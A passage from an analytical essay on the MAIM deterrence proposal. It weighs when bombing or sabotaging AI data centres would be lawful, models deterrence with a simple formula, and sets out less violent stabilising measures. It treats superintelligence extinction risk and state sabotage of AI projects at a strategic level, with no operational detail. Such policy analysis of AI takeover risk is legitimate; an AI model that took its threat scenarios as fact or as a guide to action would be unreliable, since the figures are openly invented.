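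The Red Cross view seems better suited to data centres. A canteen in a tank factory doesn't make the factory essential to the town, but a large data centre may serve thousands of organisations that have never heard of its military customer. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. That would protect people from the blast, but a hospital in Dubai would still lose the records it kept in a bombed data centre.

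Governments can reduce this danger by keeping military work out of shared data centres. The law already requires them to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attack, and Just Security gives the example of South Korea, which built a separate data centre for defence documents. Similarly, if a company trained its most advanced models in one data centre and served hospitals from another, an attack on the first would be less likely to harm patients.

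MAIM also has a timing problem. According to Just Security, a data centre is not a lawful target just because it once trained a model that an army now uses, since destroying the centre would no longer take the model away. An attacker would therefore have to strike before or during training. But at that stage, a commercial model that might one day design weapons is not yet contributing to anyone's army, so the attacker would probably have to treat the data centre as civilian.

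Someone who thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone may find these rules hopelessly narrow. A few hundred deaths in hospitals matter less than eight billion. The comparison has to include the war that an attack might start, though. Suppose that bombing a data centre lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point but brings a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people. On average it saves 80 million lives and costs 50 million. If it lowers the chance of extinction by only half a point, it saves 40 million and does more harm than good. (These numbers are invented, and a government planning an attack would have little better to go on.)

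### Whether the threat would keep the peace

Perhaps no one would ever have to carry out the threat. Most people who defend nuclear deterrence hope never to use the weapons, and Hendrycks and Khoja similarly hope that the prospect of sabotage will deter states from pursuing superintelligence.

Rehman and colleagues doubt it. A state that gives up its programme loses the programme, and so does a state whose programme gets sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose that success is worth W, that stopping is worth nothing, and that sabotage has a probability m and costs the state C on top of the lost programme. The threat deters only if

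mC > (1 − m)W, or m > W/(W + C)

If the state would lose only the programme to sabotage, C is zero and even a 99 per cent chance of sabotage will not deter it. If C is as large as W, the threat deters the state when sabotage is more than 50 per cent likely. A government that wants a reliable deterrent therefore has an incentive to threaten more damage than is needed to stop the programme, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of necessity.

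Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the rival altogether. It could steer the rival away from the most dangerous methods, such as fully autonomous AI research, and force it to spend money on protecting its data centres. This aim is more modest and more plausible than stopping the rival altogether.

But better protection has its own dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation between rivals would be dangerously unstable. States would lose their least violent options first. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree not to harden their projects too much, which would require each side to leave its most valuable research open to attack by its enemy.

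The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* that the MAIM proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clear red line and a believable threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. But a rival's progress towards superintelligence is much harder to see than a power grid going down.

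States can make a race safer by less violent means. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that rivals restrain themselves, reassure each other and become less vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, so that a state would have less reason to panic if its rival got ahead. These measures might fail against a true superintelligence, but they do not endanger hospitals. A government that has not tried them cannot claim that bombing is its last resort.

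MAIM is about great powers, but the same reasoning applies to a smaller country that refuses a limit. Suppose Brazil began a training run above a limit it had never agreed to. If the model were for medicine, it would not threaten anyone's survival, so the United States could not justify bombing the data centre as self-defence. If the model were as dangerous as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, the United States would have a much better case for bombing it, provided it had stopped similar work at home and first offered Brazil something worth having in return for stopping.
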